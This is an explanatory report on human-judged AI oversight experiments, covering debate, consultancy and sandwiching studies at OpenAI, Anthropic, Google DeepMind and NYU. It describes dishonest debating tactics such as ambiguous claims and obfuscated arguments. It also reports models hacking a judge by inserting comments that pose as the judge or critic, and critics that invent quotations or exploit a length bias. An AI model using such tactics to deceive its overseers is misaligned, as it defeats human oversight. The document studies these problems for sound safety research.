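# Human-judged AI oversight experiments run outside the AI companies

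## What is a human-judged oversight experiment?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems correctly on tasks that people cannot easily check, and the term also covers the methods researchers have proposed for solving it. The problem arises because developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. People compare or rate a system's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. When people cannot tell a right answer from one that only looks right, this training rewards both equally.

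Medical advice shows why it is hard to oversee a model that may know more than its user. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, observed that GPT-3, a language model of the time, had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit could. By default, though, it wrote like a random internet user. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, asked whether people with no clinical training could get only appropriate advice from such a model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. These people could ask a question in several ways and keep the answers that stayed consistent, but they would have no direct way of knowing whether this had worked. Someone who can't program but has to approve code has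 the same problem.

In a human-judged oversight experiment, the participants act as judges. They get help from an AI system, or from a person standing in for one, under a fixed procedure, and then decide which answer to a question is correct. The experimenters already know the right answers, so they can count how often the judges were right.

Cotra calls the underlying design sandwiching. The model is better at the task than the participants but worse than experts. The experts take no part until the end, when researchers use their judgments or an existing answer key to measure how well the participants did. Julian Michael, who led debate experiments at New York University, argued in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that if a procedure lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence that experts using it could get reliable answers to questions beyond their own ability. No sandwiching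 study can directly test this extrapolation from non-experts to experts.

### One trial, step by step

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a design that several later studies borrowed or disputed. The researchers took hard questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. A question counted as hard if most readers who had 45 seconds with the story answered it wrongly and every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

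The judge sees the question and the two answers but never the story, which the advisers can see. Researchers call this information asymmetry. The stories are fiction, so general knowledge hardly helps. In 91% of the debates, judges put each answer's chance of being correct between 45% and 55% before hearing any argument.

In a debate, the judge's advisers are two debaters who have read the story and argue for opposing answers. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns. Each turn can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software verifies as verbatim. The quotations are the only part of a speech that the judge can trust. The judge sees both speeches at the same time, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal which one it is. After each round, the judge can question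 the debaters, enters a new probability for each answer, and chooses either another round or a final verdict.

In consultancy, the procedure that debate is compared with, a single consultant argues for an answer that is randomly chosen to be right or wrong. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so a round contains as much text as a round of debate.

The final probabilities serve as verdict and confidence rating at once, and the judge's score follows from them:

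score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who enters 50–50 and stops at once scores −1. The logarithm penalizes exaggerated confidence. Before the time penalty, a judge who is rightly 80% sure and reports 80% will average about −0.72, while the same judge reporting 95% will average about −0.92. The time penalty exists because an endless debate would eventually quote the whole story, and the judge would no longer need the debaters.

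A judge's confidence matters because someone who is only 55% sure of a wrong answer knows to look further, unlike someone who is 99% sure. Studies therefore report calibration, which is how well judges' stated confidence matches their accuracy. They often measure it with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Calibration doesn't always improve when accuracy does, and a procedure can make it worse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' calibration improved after a debate and worsened after a consultancy.

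### Why a score needs a baseline

An accuracy figure on its own is little evidence that human oversight worked. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language, and let them question a language model before answering. The experimenters had picked the questions so that the model's own first answer was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's first answer every time.

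The baseline of simple deference is the score people would get by copying the model's answers. A procedure that cannot beat it gives no reason to involve a person, but beating it does not show that people can catch the model's mistakes. On a set of exam questions, Bowman and colleagues found that people alone scored 57%, the model at its best scored 66%, and people using the model scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and suggested that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a person knows 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at the others, for a score of about 55, and the model gets 60 right, spread evenly. If the person answers the familiar 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the pair scores 76 without the person correcting any of the model's mistakes.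 This source of improvement will disappear as models come to know everything their judges know. The reanalysis also found that participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right, which fits the suggestion, although people may have talked longer about harder questions.

Consultancy keeps the well-informed adviser but removes the opponent. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on human preferences. In RLHF, too, one person deals with one system that may be wrong. Since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right 50% of the time.

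That even split is also the main objection to this design. Real systems are right far more than half the time and their users know this, so users are more tempted to trust them, and with better reason, than judges in the experiment are. Recchia and colleagues therefore used open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it picked. Comparing debate with consultancy is also difficult because debate changes two things: the judge hears both sides, and each side can attack the other. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these differences with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser has seen the other's.

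| Baseline | What happens | What a procedure shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge answers without help | The help is worth having |
| Simple deference | The model's own answer stands every time | The person adds something to the model |
| Consultancy | One adviser argues for an answer assigned by chance | The procedure protects judges from a bad adviser better than questioning that adviser does |
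| Open consultancy | One adviser argues for the answer it chose | The procedure improves on ordinary use of a mostly reliable model |
| Double consultancy | The judge reads a separate case for each answer | Rebuttal itself helps |

### The argument of Irving and Askell

The case for running such experiments on people goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published in February 2019 by Irving and Askell, who were then at OpenAI. They started from the plan of teaching AI systems human values by asking people many questions. People answer badly when they are biased, lack the relevant knowledge, or face a problem too big to think through. Debate was meant to help because a judge can follow an argument that he or she could not have invented. Its promise depends on the hypothesis that the most convincing argument a debater can make is a true and useful one.

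Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the judge. Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out will reach better verdicts than he could alone, but one who clings to it will reward whichever debater flatters it, and training will then produce debaters who are good at flattery. Winning approval through the judge's errors is called judge hacking. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they admitted that this was only intuition and said that nobody knew which side people fall on.

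They listed seven matters that they thought only experiments could settle:

- how well people judge with no training
- whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without an answer key
- whether skill at judging in one subject carries over to another
- whether training makes people better at it
- which kinds of question people answer more reliably
- which rules of debate make judging easier
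- whether groups judge better than individuals

The third is the most important. Developers want oversight for questions that have no answer key, but experiments can only measure judges on questions that have one. If the skill does not transfer, good experimental results offer little reassurance. The two pointed to Philip Tetlock's forecasting research as encouragement. It found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, did so for years, and improved with practice.

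In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having two people debate in the AI's place before a human judge. They took the idea from the "Wizard of Oz" technique in research on human–computer interaction, where a person secretly operates what looks like a working machine, though they saw no need for the secrecy. With no AI involved, the study would be pure social science, and anyone with the right training could run it without waiting for better models. They expected its lessons about judges to last even if another method replaced debate, because people would not change.

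The task had to meet several conditions. The experimenters must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and neither may be able to write out a complete proof within the word limit. The judge must be able to check some facts, and tone and timing must not reveal which debater is lying. The experiment also needs enough questions and people for adequate statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The researchers also hoped for tasks that were realistic and touched known human biases. They conceded that the conditions conflict with one another, and they had tried only a few informal debates of their own.

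They worried most about a false success. The experiment should show how judges fare against the best possible debaters, but human debaters may be poor liars, especially subject experts who have spent their careers trying to be accurate. Honesty would then win because the liars were weak, which wouldn't show that it can beat a skilled AI. A related danger is the obfuscated argument, a wrong argument built so that nobody in the debate can find its flaw efficiently. Human volunteers with a few hundred characters per turn may never come up with one.

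Models have since become good enough that people no longer need to play the AI, though weak opponents remain a concern. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate before 21 human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued before people who were not experts in the subject, and the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. Judges and debaters differed instead in general ability, a gap inferred from benchmark rankings. This is closer to the situation oversight is meant for, but the gap is harder to measure than when judges have not read a story and the experimenter knows exactly what they are missing.

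Irving and Askell wanted the work done by people experienced in studying human cognition, behaviour and ethics and in designing rigorous experiments. They named psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, neuroscience and law as relevant fields, and thought a background in machine learning was unnecessary. They imagined that the eventual training of an advanced system might need thousands to tens of thousands of participants. OpenAI said in its announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), that it planned to hire such researchers full time. A computational cognitive scientist who later looked for this kind of job wrote in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* that the call had really been for quantitative researchers at about doctoral level who could program and had run many human experiments, and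 that there were perhaps zero to two such openings a year.

### What counts as such a study

This report includes a study if people give the verdicts, the experimenters know the truth independently of those verdicts, and the purpose is to test a way of overseeing AI. The first condition excludes studies with a model judge, which is a language model that gives the verdicts instead of a person. Arnesen and colleagues trained a model judge, so this report excludes their results, though their baselines are just as useful in experiments with human judges.

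Some related kinds of research can look similar to participants. A persuasion trial measures how far a message changes someone's beliefs, whether or not the message is true. An oversight experiment may record the same change, but judges score worse if they move toward the wrong answer. A productivity trial tests whether people work faster or better with an AI tool. It need not involve an adviser who may be arguing for a falsehood, or a worker who is unable to check the result. Research on human–AI teamwork is the most similar to oversight experiments. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

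An oversight experiment tests people's judgements of AI outputs against a separate standard. Preference labelling, which supplies the data for RLHF, also has people compare AI outputs, but it treats their choices as the standard. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) provides an example from outside chatbot training. Twenty participants who had doctorates or were working towards them produced 117 rankings of AI agents' attempts to reproduce published results. The researchers told them to follow their own best judgement and used the rankings to check an automated grader.

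Requiring a known correct answer excludes much of the work that most needs oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming, meaning secretly working against its overseers. Most proposed procedures would break such a problem into smaller ones and assume that a single person can judge each piece correctly, but experts would probably still disagree on some pieces. The method remains useful as long as the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and it is an open question how far that holds for this kind of research.

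## What did the AI companies' own human studies find, and did they stop?

OpenAI was running debates between people by the second half of 2019, months after Irving and Askell proposed them. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work. Irving was one of the four main researchers, and paid contractors also took part.

The researchers originally planned something close to an ordinary psychology experiment. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The researchers would compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that could be right or wrong.

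The team gave this up, partly because it expected Turk workers to rush. It switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. Instead of a statistical comparison, the team then aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. When a debate failed, the researchers worked out how the dishonest debater had won, changed the rules and tried again, mostly without outside judges.

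The work therefore mainly produced a list of dishonest tactics and of rules meant to stop them, which makes it hard to compare with later studies that report accuracy. It also used different material. The team tried hidden texts, as Michael and colleagues later did, but settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The judge can see everything the debaters see and still be confused, because the concepts are unfamiliar.

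### How ambiguous language won debates

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or answer with another question. The team responded by requiring each debater to support an answer with two to four short claims. The opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one objection. After a few rounds, the dispute would be narrow enough for the judge to settle, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

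Narrow claims have to be precise, though, and the debaters had 250 characters for an entire argument. In a debate about a floating iceberg with air inside it, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but that displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could defend it by choosing the meaning that made it true. A rule against vague claims would not have helped, because honest debaters were also vague when they had so little space.

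The proposed remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, taken when the opponent made the claim and before anyone knew which part would be attacked, and show the judge the answer. If the copy says "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it means ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies disagree, the judge can use the contradiction as evidence.

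A person's earlier state can't be copied as easily as an AI system's, so the team worked out substitutes, such as replaying the debate from an earlier point if a debater's answer surprised the opponent, or asking a teammate who had been out of the room. The team hadn't tested the teammate version when it described it. Cross-examination looked promising in several worked examples, but *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), still lists whether it helps in human experiments as an open problem. Later human debates, including those of Michael and colleagues, didn't use cross-examination.

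### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination works on a dishonest debater only if he knows where his own argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the debaters themselves could not locate, and said they had no fix. Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier. The new findings were that people could build such arguments in ordinary language and that the results were hard to tell from honest arguments.

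Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Suppose the question is whether any smaller prime divides it. The honest debater shows that a standard test reports the number as divisible, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. No prime smaller than X divides it.
2. No prime larger than X divides it.

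At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which, because anyone who could reliably do so could find the factors by repeatedly halving the range. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

Asking for more detail doesn't help. If the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each contains no factor, at most two of those claims are false. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true. Every step of the honest proof is true, so the two arguments look alike unless the judge can check an enormous number of steps.

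Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than searching for factors, so failing to find a mistake in a proof means more than failing to find factors. The physics arguments had no such giveaway, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway, then argues for it and repeats the process. After ten such claims, some are almost certainly false, but even the debater doesn't know which.

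A judge who distrusts long arguments would also distrust many honest ones, because honest arguments are often long. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for the physics questions, the arguments reached around 30 steps before they were half complete. If 30 independent steps all have to hold and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion.

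This undercut the main theoretical hope for debate. Earlier proofs had shown that a judge with limited time could settle questions whose full argument was far too long to read, because the honest debater would point the judge to the opponent's mistake. The proofs assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to fail only when it has many flaws.

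This shows that the problem exists, but not how often it would occur. Irving and Askell had worried that human debaters would be poor liars, but the debaters in these experiments knew the rules and were trying to break them. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-text debates because a dishonest debater had simpler ones available. The experiments also could not show whether an AI trained to win debates would learn to argue this way. Theorists have since proposed prover-estimator debate, a set of rules designed to avoid the problem under certain conditions, and AISI lists a test with human participants as future work.

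### Anthropic's sandwiching study

In a simpler Anthropic study in 2022, Bowman and colleagues let people question a chat assistant however they liked, with no opponent and no fixed procedure. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read a 5,000-word story, but the assistant had the story in its conversation. In each task, participants answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then a different 100 alone.

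| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

These figures come from eight people. The researchers left out the best performer in each group, who had beaten the model without its help, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Excluding them is reasonable in a sandwiching study, but it makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help. With only 100 randomly drawn questions, each score also has a standard error of up to about four or five percentage points. The gains over people working alone are well beyond chance, but the lead of about ten points over the best model result is less certain.

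Participants learned to restart the conversation when they suspected a false statement, to ask about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and to request quotations they could look up in the story. They saw the right answer after each question, so they could find out which tactics worked. Real oversight wouldn't allow this feedback, but it probably explains little of the gain, because accuracy hardly changed between the first and second half of the assisted questions.

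The results for confidence were more worrying. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant, and the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled. The four people's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and it was wrong on about 16 of those 84. On QuALITY, where people could search the story, their confidence matched their accuracy better with the assistant. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use. The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues also gives reason to doubt part of the accuracy gain.

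### Critiques and assistance for raters

OpenAI moved from two debaters to a single critic, a model that points out problems in another model's output so that a person can judge it better. Bowman and colleagues cited OpenAI's first study of this kind, from 2022, as evidence that language models can help people with difficult tasks. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's 2024 study found that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

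Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for cases where a person still adds something. Participants checked the facts in single sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The researchers had 1,918 sentences with an answer key from high-quality raters, and they recruited 475 people through Prolific, an online panel. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An AI rater that searched the web scored 87.7%.

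The AI rater was much less accurate on the sentences it was unsure about. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of the human raters. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The gain was small because people decided only 15% of the cases. It would probably be a little smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off from among those that worked best on these ones.

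They then tested ten ways of showing raters the AI's work. People who saw its verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. Those who saw only its search results and selected quotations did better. This evidence helped them when the AI was right without misleading them when it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A study that tests each participant only once would not detect this change.

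This study was large compared with Anthropic's, which had eight participants, and it used real output from a model in public use. But the AI rater was trying to be accurate, so the study provides little evidence about how people deal with a system that is trying to mislead them, which is what the OpenAI debates were meant to test.

### From human judges to model judges

Google DeepMind had meanwhile begun to run oversight experiments without human judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 conference paper, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker language models judge stronger ones. They used models instead of people to save money and test changes faster. This let them compare several judges and procedures on 128 questions from each of nine sets, using about five million model calls.

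Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did not always beat the judge's own unaided answers. It made most judges more accurate than they were unaided when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model, debate helped a little or not at all. When the judge and debaters were the same model, debate made the judge less accurate on text questions with no hidden passage.

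Debate had its clearest advantage over consultancy when the advisers chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to be convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

Kenton and colleagues listed the lack of human judges among the study's limitations and proposed a follow-up with them. They said a key uncertainty was whether people could follow and judge the arguments of a superhuman AI. They also suspected that their model judges were bad at judging debates because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly. If so, a person who is used to hearing two sides might do better than the models did. But people also get tired and are swayed by tone, and a study without human judges can't show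 which effect is larger.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind next trained models on a model judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF except that a model supplies the feedback. One copy of the model being trained solved a mathematics problem, another copy criticised the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the final answer was right. The judge didn't change during training. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure results.

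Without a critic, the model soon learned to hack the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, versus 72.6% without one, and then held up. Training directly on the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key.

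The critic could hack the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless a rule like this prevents it. With a weaker judge, the critic got away with inventing quotations.

People could hardly have supplied the verdicts for this experiment, because the judge voted eight times on every attempt at every problem throughout training. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that companies may well use an older model as the judge when they train the next one, which would make a model judge the realistic choice. But someone would still have to decide whether to trust the older model's verdicts, and the experiment did not test how well people would do that. It is also unclear whether the same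 tricks would work on people, since a human judge might lose patience with a long critique.

### Did the companies move their social scientists to other work?

The evidence shows that OpenAI intended to hire social scientists and changed the kind of research it did, but it doesn't show that staff transferred. By the time the company announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, several of its researchers had helped to organise a workshop at a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences. The hiring plan doesn't establish who took the jobs or what they did afterwards. Barnes, at least, was still at OpenAI in April 2021, when AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced her as a researcher there in an episode about debate.

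The researchers explained why they used fewer human participants. After obfuscated arguments cast doubt on whether debate could verify every answer, Barnes and Christiano turned to the question of when to trust what a model has learned from data. They thought experiments on models, or theory, would probably answer it better than experiments on people. Google DeepMind's researchers cited cost and speed.

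Bowman and Ethan Perez, who both worked on Anthropic's 2022 study, went on to co-write Khan and colleagues' 2024 debate study, which also used human judges. The latest human study by a company covered here is Google DeepMind's, published in October 2025. AISI's agenda cites a 2024 account of the same methods by Bridgers and colleagues, so some of that work is older. OpenAI's latest is the CriticGPT study of 2024. These are publication dates, and a company may run human studies that it never publishes.

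Google DeepMind comes closest to a documented shift away from human studies. Lili Janzer, Rory Greig and Tian Huey Teh, three of the six people who wrote the 2025 rater study, also co-wrote the 2026 paper on debate training, which has no human judges. An author list can't show whether a manager reassigned them, they chose the new project, or they had worked on both all along.

Rishub Jain, the first author of the rater study, continued running experiments with people. The small advantage over AI alone reportedly discouraged some of his colleagues, and he left the team. In autumn 2025 he led a project outside the company, funded mostly by SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and partly by himself. The project spent 90% of its $18,000 on human experiments. In May 2026 he left Google DeepMind, and he then co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that combines human and AI judgement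 to oversee AI systems. Jain describes himself as a research engineer and left to continue the human experiments, so his is not a case of a company moving a social scientist to other work.

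## What did the New York University group and its collaborators find?

The longest academic series of human-judged oversight experiments began at New York University (NYU) in 2022, with two studies in which debate didn't help. Samuel Bowman, the first author of Anthropic's sandwiching study, worked on all five projects. Four used questions from QuALITY, so the researchers could change the procedure while keeping the same kind of question.

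### Arguments that did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers. Each writer read a story and argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they had defended. The bonus was $0.10 for a right answer and $0.50 for a wrong one, so writers had good reason to make wrong answers convincing.

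The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They could open the story for only 90 seconds. They saw the story by itself, with both writers' quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

The researchers reported accuracy separately for three groups of questions, each with a different method of choosing the wrong answer. With the story alone, the workers were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on the group. Adding quotations raised the range to 72.3–74.0%, and adding arguments as well lowered it to 67.7–71.7%. The quotations probably helped workers find the relevant passages, but the arguments interpreting those passages didn't help. Of the 91 workers who completed a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them because they were too misleading. Workers who used the arguments were not significantly more accurate than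 those who ignored them.

Neither writer had seen the other's case, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the false one. The design was therefore closer to double consultancy than to debate. The researchers suggested that debate might need rebuttals, and six months later they tested that idea. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paid freelancers to write replies to the existing arguments. They tried out 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement.

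These judges always had the story and the quotations. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Without them, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. In both cases they abstained on the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the incentives so that answering was worthwhile only for judges who were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more often, and they were wrong about equally often with the arguments (13.3%) and without them (13.7%).

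Annotators gave a sample of the arguments an average grade above 7 out of 10, so poor writing does not obviously explain the result. With 16 judges, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its results make a large one unlikely.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges completely and recruited people who were good at arguing. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The participants served as both advisers and judges. The researchers ranked them on leaderboards and told them the right answer after each session.

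Between February and August 2023, the participants completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human advisers. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The researchers estimated that no one could score above about 92.5%, because some official answers were doubtful. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story.

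The ten-point lead is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With this many trials, the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. Participants also had more practice at debate, because the researchers didn't develop the consultancy procedure until June 2023. The lead was still barely significant (p = 0.049) after an adjustment for differences in skill between judges.

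Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a decisive piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. In feedback sessions, the participants worked out that a judge could counter this by asking for passages from the beginning and end of the story, or by asking the consultant to quote more of the text around particular lines. But a dishonest consultant could still reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence.

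Consultancy did even worse on the scoring rule than on accuracy, with an average score of −1.24, compared with −0.89 for debate. A judge who enters 50–50 and stops at once gets −1, so the judges of human consultants would have done better, on average, by asking nothing. Part of the loss came from the charge for extra rounds and part from confident errors, since a judge who gives the right answer a probability of only 5% loses 4.3 points. The average gap between judges' final confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

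Michael and colleagues thought debate could do better still. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides. More skilled debaters and more patient judges would avoid some of these errors. But the researchers admitted that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that the dishonest debaters in their experiment might have missed strategies that would have beaten the judges.

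### Why did debate help this time?

| | One round, April 2022 | Two rounds, October 2022 | Hidden story, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 debaters and researchers |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument per side | Arguments and rebuttals | Continues until the judge stops it |
| Compared with | Story and quotations, no arguments | Story and quotations, no arguments | Consultancy |
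| Accuracy in the comparison | 72.3–74.0% | 74.8% | 74% |
| Accuracy with debate | 67.7–71.7% | 72.2% | 84% |

The accuracy figures can't be compared between columns, because judges who can open the story start with an advantage. Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for their better result. Their judges had to rely on the debaters, whereas the earlier judges could skim the story and disregard the arguments. Their debaters might always face another round, so they had reason to avoid claims an opponent could refute. Their judges could also ask questions.

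*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* later helped to separate these explanations. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds, and judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than judges who only read a transcript. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Hiding the story therefore looks more important than unlimited length or letting judges ask questions, although none of these studies changed one feature at a time with human judges.

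The comparison also changed. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to the story and the quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one. Debate could pass the second test but fail the first, because an opponent may protect the judge from a misleading adviser even if the judge would do just as well with both sides' quotations and no arguments. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was more accurate with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Nobody in the series tried this on people who couldn't see the story. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations.

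### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues, from University College London, Anthropic and several smaller organisations, had language models debate instead of people. They reused NYU's hidden stories and consultancy baseline. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, then selected the one it rated most persuasive. Consultants' speeches were produced the same way, with twice as many words each.

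The researchers recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation company, and kept 21. They selected judges by how well their verdicts agreed with other judges' and by the quality of their written explanations. They did not use the answer key to select judges, since an overseer of a real system wouldn't have one. In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and got no feedback.

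| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The 60% for people without help comes from a separate experiment on 24 other questions, because a judge can't answer the same question twice. Debate led consultancy by ten points, as it did at NYU, and the lead was statistically significant both for judges who read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and for judges who could question the models (p = 0.048). Since the verdicts came from only 21 people and 47 questions, they are weaker evidence than 953 independent trials would be.

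The judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, and in debates they tended to be underconfident. Their confidence is therefore useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts that were based on transcripts and had less than 75% confidence, 65% of the transcript-based verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. Pooling up to six people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to 95–98%.

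Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts. In 67% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues found much the same pattern with human advisers.

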